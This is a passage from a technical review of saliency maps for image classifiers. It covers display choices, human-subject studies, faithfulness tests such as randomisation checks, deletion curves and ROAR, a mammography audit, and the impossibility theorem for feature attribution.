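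Clipping makes faint pixels easier to see by giving all values above some limit the same brightness. Suppose a reader should be able to see the pixels that make up 75% of the fireboat map's total. The faintest of these has a value about one twenty-fifth of the largest, so if the largest appears at 255, the faintest appears at about 10, which looks black. Clipping the top 1% of pixels reduces the ratio from 25 to five, so the faintest appears at about 50 and becomes visible. However, the top 1% then all look equally important.

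Smilkov and colleagues also clip the top 1% of pixels, and say that maps may otherwise be almost entirely black. Captum's default instead clips the largest values that together make up 2% of the map's total. In the fireboat map, those would be fewer than 130 pixels, whereas the top 1% of a million-pixel image is 10,000 pixels.

Sundararajan and colleagues tested clipping with five ophthalmologists, using maps for a network that detects diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease. Two of the doctors judged each of 87 retinal photographs. They preferred the unclipped map about twice as often as the clipped one. The unclipped maps missed important features more often but highlighted irrelevant ones less often. With another 51 photographs, the doctors preferred outlines around the main regions to the clipped map, again by about two to one, although the outlines missed features more often. Both images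 in each pair were based on the same contributions, so these preferences depend only on how the contributions were drawn.

The experiment did not measure whether either display improved diagnosis. The doctors judged relevance by medical standards. One clipped map highlighted a notch in the retinal photograph that is not a sign of the disease. The researchers suspect that photographs from some makes of camera included an unusual share of certain kinds of case, and that the network had learned to use the notch. A developer would need to see the notch highlighted, even though a doctor would be right to call it medically irrelevant.

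### A separate scale for every image

Software usually rescales each map to its own largest value. If the positive contributions are 0.3 and 0.9 in one photograph and 0.003 and 0.009 in another, the two maps look identical. Rescaling is also why Grad-CAM could produce a vivid "boxer" map when the network gave that class almost no probability. Captum warns the user only if the value it divides by is below 0.00001. It can add a colour bar, but the bar shows the rescaled numbers, not the original ones. Readers therefore can't use such maps to compare the strength of the evidence in two photographs, or for two classes in one photograph.

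Gaze heat maps have the same problem. Agrawal and colleagues drew gaze densities for three images in four ways, with densities that ranged from nearly uniform to sharply peaked. With a separate scale for each image, the nearly uniform density seemed to have a strong pattern. A shared scale made the images comparable but hid the weaker detail. Contour lines that enclose fixed shares of the gaze exaggerated the pattern in the nearly uniform density and suppressed the smaller peaks in the sharply peaked one.

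Their own display starts by dividing the density at each place by the density of a completely flat map. It then converts this ratio, *d*, to a colour strength:

*f*(*d*) = 20 × (1 − exp(−*d*/20))

The maximum is 20. A place with the flat map's density gets 5% of the full colour, a place with 20 times that density gets 63%, and a place with 100 times gets 99%. Contour lines mark each fourfold change in density, and a thicker line marks the flat map's density.

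Suppose a density ranges only from 0.9 to 1.1 times the flat value. A separate scale would stretch this range from the coldest colour to the hottest. In the new display, the colour strength varies only between 4.4% and 5.4%, so the whole picture is pale, and the thicker contour is the only line. Agrawal and colleagues compared the four displays by eye and did not test whether readers interpret the new one more accurately, but the arithmetic shows that it fixes the false pattern.

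A similar approach could work for contribution maps, because their values are in units of the class score. Two maps for the same classifier and class could share a scale on which full colour always means a contribution of, say, 0.1 to the class score. This would work less well for raw gradients, which have no natural reference value.

### Colours and overlays

Captum's maps run from white to dark blue by default, so the most important pixels are the darkest. Many other maps use a rainbow scale. One such scale, jet, runs from dark blue through light green and yellow to dark red, so its lightest colours mark middling values. In a black-and-white print of a jet map, the most and least important places both turn dark. The changes of hue can also look like boundaries where the values rise smoothly.

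*The Manifold Hypothesis for Gradient-Based Explanations* (2022) includes code that changes a saliency map's values before colouring it. The code rescales the map, averages the colour channels, and separates the values above 75% of the maximum from the rest. It blurs the high values, rescales both parts again, and adds them, with a weight of 0.8 for the high values and 0.2 for the rest. A pixel that starts at nearly three-quarters of the peak value, just below the cut-off, ends up at about a quarter of it if it lies far from any peak. The code then applies the jet colour map and blends the result equally with the photograph.

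Blending the map with the photograph shows which object a bright patch belongs to, but also makes the final colour depend on the photograph. The same map value looks lighter over a white dog than over a dark lawn. Both Captum and Sundararajan et al. put the map over a greyscale copy of the photograph so that the photograph's colours don't mix with the map's. Outlines leave more of the photograph visible, but don't show differences in importance within the outlined area.

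Another display multiplies the photograph by the map, so unimportant areas turn black. Smilkov and colleagues note that this can create sharp edges that come from the photograph, not the map. A reader could take such an edge as a sign that the classifier relied on the object's outline.

Readers of any saliency map need to know which class it explains, what score the classifier gave that class, and whether the colours distinguish positive from negative values. Sundararajan and colleagues recommend printing all three beside the map.

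### "Where" and "what"

Even a correct map with a suitable display leaves out much of what the classifier did. Müller (2024), in *How Explainable AI Affects Human Performance*, describes the main gap as the difference between "where" and "what". If the ball is bright in the map for "tennis ball", the classifier may have responded to its round shape, its colour or its fuzzy surface, and the map would look the same in each case. To find out which, an experimenter could recolour the ball or change its texture and run the classifier again.

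A map also gives each place a single number, which can't show how places combine to affect the score. In the earlier fur example, where the dog score was min(1, *a* + *b*), integrated gradients gave each patch of fur 0.5. If the score were *a* × *b* instead, each patch would still get 0.5, even though this classifier needs both patches and the first needs only one.

*AtomEx* (2026) uses scorecards that can express such rules. A scorecard divides the image into coloured groups of parts, and each group scores points if it covers enough of the picture. On the card for a beagle detector, the red group is worth five points, each of the other four groups is worth two, and the answer is "yes" at six points or more. Red plus any other group is therefore enough, and so are any three groups without red. The groups come from a simplified stand-in for the classifier, so the card is only as accurate as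 that stand-in. Thirty volunteers studied cards like this, each with six solved examples, and then predicted the detectors' answers for new photographs without being told what the detectors were meant to detect.

Other researchers have kept the map and added the missing information. Some show pictures that the classifier treats as similar to the highlighted region, and others list the concepts that it detected. In every study of these combinations that Müller reviewed, people did better than with an ordinary map. A set of maps arranged as a tree, showing how different regions affect the classifier's confidence, also helped people predict which regions mattered. Müller cautions that researchers often design these comparisons to make a new method look good.

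### What helps people understand a classifier

Müller's review covers 68 studies, published between 2016 and 2024, of how people perform tasks with classifier saliency maps. In the 47 studies that included a comparison without maps, maps improved performance in 26, made no difference in 33 and made it worse in 14. These counts add up to more than 47 because a study could find different effects for different tasks or pictures. The counts are a poor guide to the size of the effects. Müller did not exclude weak studies, and only about half of the 68 reported any statistical analysis.

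Results depended more on the task than on the method used to make the map. Maps were most consistently useful for revealing that a classifier relied on something it shouldn't. In two studies by Adebayo and colleagues that Müller describes, people who saw maps were less likely to recommend a faulty classifier for sale and more likely to recommend a sound one, though they did not fully reject the faulty one. The maps helped when a classifier had learned a misleading association, but not when its training labels were wrong or some of its weights had been reset. In those cases, people tended to ignore the maps and judge by the predicted labels.

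In three experiments by Colin and colleagues (2022), also in Müller's review, participants always had to predict a classifier's output. Saliency maps helped them when the classifier had a bias, and when it correctly distinguished two very similar kinds of leaf. The maps did not help when the classifier often confused two similar classes. Müller suggests that the maps in that experiment looked almost the same whether the classifier was right or wrong. For example, a classifier that confuses two species of fox may use the right part of the image and still give the wrong answer.

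Colin and colleagues also gave some people image saliency maps, which contain no information about the classifier. These people predicted its output less well than people who had no map. The benefit of the real maps therefore came from what they showed about the classifier, not simply from highlighting part of the picture.

Professional developers told interviewers that maps helped them form and test ideas about what a classifier was using. But some stopped looking for problems once a few examples seemed to confirm one. In another study, people could not always tell from the maps whether a classifier relied on the content of a picture or on a caption printed in it.

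### What happens when people classify the picture

Maps were much less useful when people had to classify the picture themselves. According to Müller, they did not help people decide whether an everyday object matched a label or estimate the age of a face. Even deliberately distorted maps made no difference to the age estimates. People already know where a face is, and the hard part is estimating age from wrinkles. The studies that found a benefit for ordinary classification mostly compared maps with random guessing or randomly chosen regions.

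Medical experts usually gained nothing either. In a study of eye disease by Sayres and colleagues, maps improved doctors' accuracy when the disease was present but led them to diagnose it in healthy eyes. In a study of bone fractures, the effect of a map's design varied with the reader's experience. More experienced radiologists did better with detailed maps than with coarse ones. Less experienced ones did better with ordinary heat maps than with maps that used red and blue to show whether a fracture was present or absent.

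Maps can also make people trust a classifier too much. Müller found several studies in which maps made people agree with the classifier more often without making their answers more accurate. In one, people with maps agreed more with the classifier's uncertain predictions and less with its confident ones. In another, maps that highlighted sensible parts of the image led people to agree whether or not the prediction was correct. For example, a map centred on the dog makes the label "husky" seem justified, even if the dog is a malamute.

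Teaching is an exception. In two studies, people who learned to distinguish similar categories with maps as feedback were more accurate in a later test. Maps from one of three methods tested also helped experienced chess players choose moves. Maps from the other two made the players worse by highlighting too many squares or too few.

Müller concludes that maps help when the hard part is knowing where to look. This fits the results, but she derived her categories from the same studies they explain, so the rule still needs to be tested in new experiments. She also admits that the categories can be hard to separate. For example, she classed deciding whether part of a picture matches a word as a task about the picture, but accepting or rejecting a classifier's label as a task about the classifier, although the two tasks have the same structure.

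### Can people recognise what a map shows?

Some experiments hide everything except a map's brightest regions and ask people to classify what remains. In *Interpretability is in the eye of the beholder*, Müller, Thoß and colleagues measured people's speed and errors on this task. People could easily classify landscapes and indoor scenes from the regions Grad-CAM chose, but not single objects. The reverse was true for XRAI, which also selects connected regions, so no single method is the most readable for every kind of picture. The regions that were easy for people were largely the same ones that were easy for a neural network.

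*MorphoSHAP* (2026) uses a similar task, in which 43 participants saw a heat map beside a masked picture and answered the question "What is this object?" They then saw the original photograph with its correct label and chose the clearest and most accurate explanation. Participants can judge whether a map marks the object, but they cannot know what the classifier used. If a classifier recognised dogs by the grass around them, an accurate map would highlight the grass and would probably do badly on both parts of the test.

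In *Disentangling Hallucinations* (2026), 200 people from 21 countries each looked at 31 pictures containing at least two kinds of object and used a heat map to work out which object the model was focusing on. This tests whether people can tell one class's map from another's, which is difficult with many gradient maps. The volunteers in *AtomEx* instead had to predict the model's next answer, which this study did not test.

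*Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (2026) used ratings instead. Its 65 participants were graduate students with at least a year's experience in computer vision. Each rated 60 gradient maps from three versions of a classifier, one trained normally and two trained to resist small, deliberate changes to the picture. One statement they rated was "Based on this explanation, I trust the model's classification." A high rating is desirable only when the classification is correct, and Müller's review shows that people often like maps that don't improve their accuracy.

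## Testing whether a map shows what the classifier uses

People tend to accept a map that highlights a sensible part of the picture, whether or not the classifier relies on that part. Researchers therefore test maps by changing the network, the picture or the training data and checking whether the map fits the result, rather than by judging how the map looks.

### Faithfulness, plausibility and localisation

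A saliency map is faithful to the degree that it reflects what the classifier uses, and plausible if people find it reasonable. Localisation scores measure how well the map's bright area overlaps an object that somebody has outlined.

A faithful map can get a localisation score close to zero when a classifier relies on the background. For example, if the classifier uses the lawns in dog pictures, a faithful map highlights the lawn and misses the dog. A map that marks the dog would score well without revealing that the classifier relies on the lawn.

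An annotator who outlines a tumour cannot tell from the picture which evidence a network relies on, so Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues treat outlined objects only as a proxy for that evidence.

In *Assessing Representation Semantics Under Language Pretraining in Fine-Grained Classification*, Kibria and Lafond (2026) measured faithfulness and localisation separately. They compared two vision transformers that name bird species, one of which had first learned to produce captions. The caption-trained network's maps put less of their brightness on the background. Hiding the brightest patches also lowered this network's confidence more than the other's, which is some evidence that its maps mark what it uses. The background result alone would show only that the maps looked better.

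### Randomising the network's weights

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, proposed as a minimal requirement that a map should change when the classifier does. They replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, starting with the layer that computes the class scores and working back towards the pixels. After each step they made the map again and compared it with the original. A fully random network has learned nothing, so if its map looks the same as the original, the map cannot show what the trained network learned.

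"Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps" also describes a test in which a new network is trained on shuffled labels until it has memorised more than 95% of them. This network does no better than chance on new pictures, and its maps should differ from those of a network trained on the correct labels.

Raw gradients and Grad-CAM passed both tests. Guided backpropagation failed, as did its combination with Grad-CAM, because its maps hardly changed even when every weight was random. They looked much like the output of an edge detector, a simple filter that uses no classifier.

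Integrated gradients and gradient × input gave mixed results. The outline of a bird stayed visible in their maps after the researchers had randomized many layers, and the ranking of pixels by absolute value stayed similar. When the researchers ranked the pixels by signed value instead, the correlation with the original ranking fell to about zero almost at once. Both methods multiply a gradient by pixel values, so the photograph remains visible in the map whatever the gradient is.

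Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, later questioned whether a method that fails the test, by giving similar maps for trained and random networks, must be ignoring the network. They point out that a picture of a handwritten digit contains nothing but the digit, so a random network may respond to it just as a trained one should. They built tasks where the two maps ought to differ. In one, the network had to detect whether the bottom half of a digit was missing. Guided backpropagation then gave clearly different maps for the trained and random networks, so it passed. Yona and Greenfeld still hold that a map must depend on the model, but they suspect that the test is too weak to separate good methods from bad ones.

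A stronger objection concerns passing. Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, show that noise does very well. A common measure of how alike two maps are, the structural similarity index, includes the factor

(2σ_AB + *c*) / (σ_A² + σ_B² + *c*)

where σ_A² and σ_B² are the variances of the two maps in a small patch, σ_AB is their covariance and *c* is a small constant. If the maps are unrelated, the covariance is zero and the factor is close to zero. A program that ignored the classifier and printed fresh random dots each time would therefore get an almost perfect score. Raw gradients are noisy, which may account for part of their good result.

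Binder and colleagues also argue that a faithful map should stay partly the same when some of the classifier's weights are randomised. If the early layers don't respond to a patch of plain lake surface, later layers can't use it, whatever their weights, so that patch should stay dark on the map. Strong activations also tend to remain influential after randomisation. Suppose two equally large groups of inputs feed a neuron, and one group is ten times as active as the other. With random weights, when the strong group's total contribution is positive, the weak group's total exceeds it only about 3% of the time.

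Randomising one layer barely changes the output of some networks. A ResNet, for example, has skip connections, which copy activations past a layer. When Binder and colleagues randomised one late layer of a ResNet-34, both the class scores and the maps made by layer-wise relevance propagation stayed strongly correlated with the originals. A map that changed completely would have been misleading, because the scores had changed little.

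They conclude that the test should only pass or fail methods, not rank those that pass. Sarpong and Commey likewise call the test necessary but not sufficient. *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of evaluation methods, credits Hedström and colleagues with a later version that averages the results over noisy copies of each picture to make them more stable.

Researchers still use the test, with more caution. *Playing the network backward* (2026) leaves out structural similarity because Binder and colleagues criticised it. In *qZACH-ViT* (2026), the ranking of patches in one type of map became negatively correlated with the original after full randomisation, and the brightest tenth of patches overlapped by 0.109, where chance is 0.10. The cosine similarity was still 0.963, which looks like a clear failure, but it was the wrong measure here because it is close to 1 for almost any two smooth maps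 without negative values.

*Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) randomised the last three layers of a VGG-16 network and found that one method's maps ranked the pixels almost exactly as before, with a correlation of about 1.00. The unchanged early layers explain some of the similarity. But the randomised layers turn features into class scores, so a map that doesn't respond to changes in them can reveal little about why the network chose "dog" over "cat".

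### Deletion and insertion curves

A more direct test is to hide the pixels with the highest values in the map and record how far the class probability falls. Petsiuk and colleagues, who developed RISE, popularised two versions. The deletion test starts with the whole photograph and removes pixels in order, from the highest map value to the lowest. The insertion test starts with an empty or blurred picture and restores the pixels in the same order. Each test plots the class probability as a curve and summarises it by the area underneath. A good map should have a small deletion area, because the probability falls early, and a large insertion area, because it recovers early.

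The two can differ, as in the earlier fur example, where either patch of fur is enough for the full dog score and the grass has no effect. The table gives the areas for three maps that rank the patches differently.

| Ranking, brightest first | Deletion area (lower is better) | Insertion area (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Fur *a*, fur *b*, grass | 0.50 | 0.83 |
| Fur *a*, grass, fur *b* | 0.83 | 0.83 |
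| Grass, fur *a*, fur *b* | 0.83 | 0.50 |

Deletion gives the same area for the map that ranks grass second as for the map that ranks it first, because the classifier's score stays at 1 until both patches of fur are gone. Insertion does not penalise the map that ranks grass second, because one patch of fur is enough to restore the score. Only the deletion and insertion areas together distinguish all three maps.

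Published results usually compare a map's order with a random order. *Toward Deployable Bangla Sign Language Recognition with Expert-Validated Data* (2026) reports a deletion area of 0.081 for Grad-CAM and 0.211 for random deletion, averaged over 200 pictures. The insertion areas were 0.888 and 0.605. The paper concludes that the highlighted region is the evidence that the network relies on. The region clearly matters, but a random order is easy to beat. A program that found the hand in each picture without using the classifier might do about as well as Grad-CAM.

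Whatever replaces the removed pixels also affects the result, as it does for maps made by hiding parts of the image. Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026) measured this effect in *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*. They trained a vision transformer to sort breast MRI scans into three classes and ran the deletion test with four ways of removing patches. Three filled the patches with a fixed brightness. The fourth, attention masking, leaves the patches out of the network's computation, so nothing has to replace them. The table gives deletion areas for patches removed in random order and for three kinds of map. Gradient attention rollout is a class-specific version of attention rollout.

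| Removal | Random order | Grad-CAM | Gradient attention rollout | HiResCAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 0.355 | 0.347 | 0.346 | 0.358 |
| White | 0.409 | 0.332 | 0.342 | 0.383 |
| Darkest value in the scan | 0.476 | 0.323 | 0.327 | 0.388 |
| Attention masking | 0.512 | 0.336 | 0.336 | 0.417 |

With black patches, the maps did about as well as a random order. The black was darker than anything in the scans, so the patches probably disrupted the network wherever they were placed. With attention masking, the maps' results differed from chance and from each other. Poolpol and colleagues say that the ranking of methods depends strongly on the type of removal. The evidence for this is weaker at the top of the table, where the first-ranked method changes but the uncertainty ranges of the two best methods overlap in every row. The network was right only 57% of the time, so the ranking may not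 apply to more accurate networks.

Poolpol and colleagues also show that the test favours maps made for one class. When they averaged Grad-CAM's maps over the three classes, its deletion area with attention masking rose from 0.336 to 0.475. Raw attention from the last layer, which is the same for every class, scored 0.407. Much of Grad-CAM's lead over raw attention in an ordinary comparison comes from its access to the class score.

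### Retraining after removal

A fall in the class probability may mean that the removed pixels held the evidence, or only that the network was not trained on pictures with pixels removed. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, tried to separate these causes by retraining. Their test, ROAR ("remove and retrain"), replaces the highest-ranked pixels in every training and test picture with the average colour, then trains a new network from scratch on the altered pictures. If accuracy still falls, the missing information is the likely cause, because the new network was trained on pictures altered in the same way.

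With 90% of pixels removed at random, an existing ResNet-50 classified 0.5% of ImageNet photographs correctly. Networks retrained on photographs altered in the same way reached 63.5%, compared with 76.7% on intact photographs. Most of the existing network's drop in accuracy therefore came from the altered photographs being unlike those it was trained on.

Hooker and colleagues then tested 18 ways of ranking pixels, making 540 altered datasets and training five networks on each. Gradients, guided backpropagation and integrated gradients did no better than random rankings. Ordinary SmoothGrad didn't help either. Two SmoothGrad variants did much better than random rankings. One squares the noisy gradients before averaging them, and the other takes their variance.

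These results caused alarm about gradient maps, but ROAR tests a retrained network, not the original classifier. Suppose a faithful map shows that a classifier recognises dogs by their lawns. If the lawns are removed, a new network can learn to recognise the dogs themselves, so its accuracy may hardly fall and the faithful map will get a bad score. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that the retrained network is a different model, and that accuracy may not fall until every copy of redundant information is removed. They reasonably argue that a fall in accuracy is still good evidence for a map, but the absence of a fall is much weaker evidence against one.

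Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, found another problem. The shape of the hole can reveal the class. Imagine a task where the network must say whether an object is on the left or the right. A good map marks the object, so removing the marked pixels leaves a hole on the same side. The retrained network can read the answer from the hole, its accuracy stays high, and the good map looks bad. In their notation,

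*I*(*x*′; *C*) = *I*(*x*′; *C* | *M*) + *I*(*M*; *C*) − *I*(*M*; *C* | *x*′)

where *I* is the information that two things share, *C* is the class, *M* is the shape of the hole and *x*′ is the altered picture. The term *I*(*x*′; *C* | *M*) is the information in the remaining pixels, which the test is supposed to measure. *I*(*M*; *C*) is the leak. If the fill is a colour that never occurs in the photographs, the network can recover the hole's shape exactly, the last term is zero, and the whole leak counts.

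ROAD ("remove and debias") fills each hole left by removed pixels with values interpolated from neighbouring pixels, plus a little noise, so that the hole's outline is hard to find. With this fill, results with and without retraining were similar enough to skip the retraining, which saved 99% of the computation.

ROAR and ROAD still seem to favour blurry maps, a persistent bias reported in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023). In *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021), smoothing one method's maps improved their ROAR score on small photographs until it was similar to Grad-CAM's, although smoothing adds no information about the classifier. A likely reason is that a retrained network can rebuild scattered missing pixels from their neighbours, but cannot rebuild a large solid patch.

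### Disagreement between methods and between tests

Saliency methods often give different maps for the same prediction. In *qZACH-ViT*, gradient and occlusion maps of an eye scan marked a narrow region near the bottom, while a Grad-CAM map spread over a much wider area. Disagreement shows that something is wrong only when two methods are supposed to measure the same thing. Occlusion and RISE, for example, measure different things, so their maps can differ without either being wrong.

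Tests of faithfulness are supposed to measure the same thing, but they also disagree. On 1,000 ImageNet pictures, Binder and colleagues blurred the regions that each map ranked highest. Blurring the regions chosen by guided backpropagation, which had failed the randomisation test, lowered the class probability much more than blurring those chosen by raw gradients or integrated gradients. Layer-wise relevance propagation also did better than those two methods, despite a poor randomisation score. Binder and colleagues take this as a reason to distrust the randomisation scores. But blurring mainly destroys edges, which almost any image classifier needs, so a method that works like an edge detector could do well on this test without revealing much about a particular network.

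Different maps can also get similarly good scores. Poolpol and colleagues found that Grad-CAM and gradient attention rollout had nearly the same removal scores, although their maps of scans without lesions looked noticeably different.

### Planted features and accidental ones

Experimenters can avoid some of this uncertainty by building a task in which they know what the classifier must use. Birchfield did this by adding a white square to car pictures. Yona and Greenfeld joined pairs of small photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, and trained a network to name the one that belonged to a group of five classes. The other photograph gave no clue to the answer, and the two could appear in either position. Raw gradients and guided backpropagation highlighted the espresso and left the baboon dark, while maps of an untrained network marked both photographs.

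This kind of test assumes that the network can succeed in only one way. Yona and Greenfeld's network was correct about 77% of the time, so it must have relied mostly on the correct photograph, but it could have used any part of that photograph. They also judged the maps by eye. Passing the test shows that a method can distinguish between two halves of a picture, which is much easier than finding an unexpected cue in an ordinary photograph.

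The best-known success with an ordinary photograph is the "Clever Hans" case, named after a horse in early twentieth-century Germany that seemed to do arithmetic but was actually responding to its questioner's posture. Lapuschkin and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, applied layer-wise relevance propagation to a classifier that recognised horses. For some pictures, the brightest area of the map was over a line of text in the corner naming the photograph's source. About a fifth of the horse pictures in the collection had such a tag. When they removed the tag, the classifier no longer recognised the horse, and when they pasted it onto a picture of a car, the classifier labelled the picture "horse".

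The map suggested the explanation, and the edited pictures confirmed it. The case was also favourable, because the cue was small, visible, in a fixed place and plainly unrelated to horses.

In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) tested whether saliency maps reveal a classifier's reliance on an artefact to someone who doesn't know what to look for. They trained classifiers that verifiably relied on an artefact added to the training pictures. The maps were ineffective at revealing it, especially when the artefact was a blurred background, which has no outline to highlight. Some maps also pointed to an artefact when the classifier did not rely on it. A map that shows no artefact is therefore poor evidence that the classifier doesn't rely on one.

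### An audit of mammography maps

Jaheen (2026) combined several of these tests in *Do Saliency Maps Fail Dense Breasts?* to find out why saliency maps of mammograms sometimes miss the cancer. Dense breast tissue and many cancers both look white on a mammogram, so the tissue can hide a cancer. If saliency maps are also worse in dense breasts, they are least useful for the patients whose mammograms are hardest to read.

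The audit used 1,345 mammograms with cancers that radiologists had outlined, 632 of them from dense breasts. Jaheen trained three types of convolutional network to tell malignant lesions from benign ones. Each type had five versions, so that every patient's images were classified by one that had not trained on them. Jaheen then made Grad-CAM, integrated gradients and occlusion maps.

One score counts a hit if the map's brightest point lies within 5 millimetres of the outlined cancer. The other, called energy lift, is

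log₂(average brightness inside the lesion / average brightness in the rest of the breast)

Lift is the base-2 logarithm of the ratio between the lesion's share of the map's brightness and its share of the breast's area. An evenly bright map scores 0, and each extra bit doubles the ratio. If a lesion covers 1.3% of the breast and receives 5% of the brightness, the ratio is about 4 and the lift is about 2 bits. Jaheen mixes a small amount of an even map into the saliency map so that the score stays finite when the lesion is completely dark.

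Grad-CAM's brightest point hit 44% of cancers in dense breasts and 58% in other breasts. The table shows the gaps for all three methods. A negative number means the maps were worse in dense breasts. The last column adjusts for differences between the cases, such as lesion size and type.

| Map | Gap in hits per 100 cancers | Gap in lift (bits) | Gap in lift after adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | −14.1 | −0.86 | −0.15 |
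| Integrated gradients | −10.4 | −0.62 | +0.10 |
| Occlusion | −12.7 | −1.27 | −0.56 |

Much of the gap came from the type of cancer. Clusters of tiny calcium specks made up 59% of the cancers in dense breasts and 32% in the others, and the maps scored them 1.81 bits lower than solid lumps. After adjustment for case differences, only occlusion still had a statistically significant gap, and it came mainly from one of the three networks. When Jaheen let the effects of these differences vary between methods, which fitted the data better, none of the gaps was significant. The adjustment may also remove too much of the gap, because density can affect which types of cancer radiologists find.

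Two controls tested whether the image alone could explain the unadjusted gaps. One was the contrast map, which uses no classifier. It subtracts a heavily blurred copy of the mammogram from a slightly blurred one to mark small spots that stand out. It scored 0.44 bits lower in dense breasts, which shows that cancers stand out less there. The gaps for the classifier maps were larger than this by 0.42 bits for Grad-CAM, 0.18 for integrated gradients and 0.83 for occlusion. Only the difference for occlusion was significant after correction for the number of tests.

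Results were clearer in the control that used networks with random weights, whose maps showed no density gap. The gap in trained networks was larger by 0.84 bits for Grad-CAM and by 0.67 bits for integrated gradients, which Jaheen tested on one type of network. Both differences were significant, so these gaps depend on what the networks learned.

Jaheen next tested faithfulness by removing pixels and filling the holes with ROAD's method. In 94% to 99% of images, removing the brightest 1% to 20% of breast pixels lowered the malignancy score more than removing the darkest pixels did. This is a weak test, because the darkest pixels may lie in empty-looking tissue, but it shows that the maps nearly always contained some information about the classifier.

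Another measure, lesion-specific reliance, does not use the maps. It records how far the malignancy score falls when the cancer is filled in from the surrounding tissue, then subtracts the average fall when up to five areas of the same shape elsewhere in the breast are filled in the same way. A positive value means that the classifier depends more on the lesion than on other tissue. The value was 0.34 lower in dense breasts, and 0.24 lower after adjustment. The classifiers were also less accurate at telling malignant images from benign ones in dense breasts, with AUCs of 0.755 and 0.820.

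Some of the maps that missed a cancer may therefore have accurately shown that the classifier wasn't using it. A better classifier might fix that, but a better mapping method would not. The reliance measure may also understate how much the classifier uses a lesion in a dense breast. Surrounding tissue there can look like a cancer, so filling in the lesion may change the image less.

### What the impossibility theorem rules out

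These experiments test particular maps of particular networks, but *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves a general limit on contribution maps from methods that satisfy both completeness and linearity. Completeness fixes the total of the contributions. Linearity means that if the score is a sum of separate functions, one for each pixel, each pixel gets the contribution it would get from its own function alone. Integrated gradients and SHAP, a popular method based on Shapley values, have both properties.

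The theorem concerns questions about small or moderate changes to the present picture, such as whether brightening a pixel by up to 10% would raise the score. It has two conditions:

- The pixel can vary continuously over the range in question, and the baseline lies at least partly outside that range.
- The possible classifiers include ones that behave in any chosen way inside the range and follow straight-line pieces outside it. Ordinary ReLU networks are flexible enough for this.

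Suppose someone uses only the contributions to decide whether a classifier has a certain behaviour. Under these conditions, the theorem states that

guaranteed detection rate ≤ worst-case false-alarm rate

The detection rate is the lowest across all classifiers with the behaviour, and the false-alarm rate is the highest across all classifiers without it. A coin toss makes the two rates equal, so no rule based on contributions can guarantee better results than a coin toss.

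For example, a classifier might take a single pixel as input, with a score of 0.5 at the pixel's actual brightness of 0.8 and a score of 0 at the black baseline. Completeness requires the pixel's contribution to equal the difference between the two scores, which is 0.5. But a flexible classifier can produce both scores whether its score is rising, falling or flat near 0.8, so the contribution doesn't show how the score responds to small changes in brightness. A contribution of zero doesn't show this either, because the score could be the same at both points and still change steeply at 0.8.

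The guarantee covers the worst case, and networks trained on real pictures might behave better. Bilodeau and colleagues tested this by training ten networks on each of three collections of small images. They checked how well each method could be used to tell whether raising or lowering one pixel by up to 10% of its range would increase the output, and whether the output was unusually sensitive to that pixel. Integrated gradients and SHAP did little better than chance. So did gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME, which the theorem doesn't cover. On simple tables of data, such as measurements of wine, gradients and the other local methods sometimes did much better.

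The image experiments are a harsh test because a small change to one pixel in a photograph usually has almost no effect, and people read maps by region. But the theorem also applies to regions, because its proof extends to groups of pixels.

Defenders of contribution maps can reply that the maps only describe the difference from a chosen baseline. In the one-pixel example, the score is exactly 0.5 higher than it would be with a black pixel, and the theorem doesn't contradict this. But this narrower reading doesn't support inferences that people often make. For example, Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of clinical trials that took Shapley values near zero to mean that an entry requirement had no effect on patients' survival.

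The theorem leaves other routes open. If the score is simply a weighted sum of the pixels, contributions do reveal how it responds to changes. For an ordinary network, the gradient reliably shows the effect of a sufficiently small change. For larger changes, Bilodeau and colleagues recommend altering the picture and running the classifier repeatedly. Suppose the score never changes faster than *L* per unit of brightness, and someone wants to know whether it changes by at least ε when a pixel varies by up to δ. With *n* random trials, their test never gives a false alarm, and its detection rate is at least

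1 − (1 − 2ε / (*L*δ))ⁿ

With *L* = 1, ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, five trials detect the effect of one pixel at least 92% of the time. The number of trials needed grows exponentially with the number of pixels, and ten pixels need about 20,000 trials for a detection rate above 90%. Testing a whole photograph this way is impossible, so an investigator has to choose a few places or a few specific edits. A map can help with that choice, as it did with the tag in the horse pictures, even if it can't establish what the classifier uses.

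## Do classifiers' maps match where people look?

Some studies compare classifier saliency maps with where people look, usually by checking whether a saliency map is bright in the same places as a gaze heat map of the same picture. If each map accurately records what it is supposed to measure, the comparison can show whether classifiers and people rely on similar parts of a picture. A good match doesn't make a saliency map faithful, because faithfulness tests compare the map with the classifier's behaviour.

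### Making two maps comparable

A classifier saliency map may have only 196 values, some of them negative, in units of a class score. A gaze heat map of the same photograph has a value for every pixel, and its total may depend on how long people looked. Stefani and colleagues put both into the same form in four steps:

1. Resize the map to the size of the photograph.
2. Replace negative values with zero.
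3. Subtract the lowest value and divide by the range, so that the map runs from 0 to 1.
4. Divide by the total, so that the map sums to one.

Very different maps can come out of these steps identical, as these examples with four places show.

| Original values | What is special about the map | After the four steps |
|---|---|---|
| 6, 3, 1, −2 | The fourth place counts against the class | 0.6, 0.3, 0.1, 0 |
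| 0.06, 0.03, 0.01, 0 | All the evidence is very weak | 0.6, 0.3, 0.1, 0 |
| 106, 103, 101, 100 | The map is almost even | 0.6, 0.3, 0.1, 0 |

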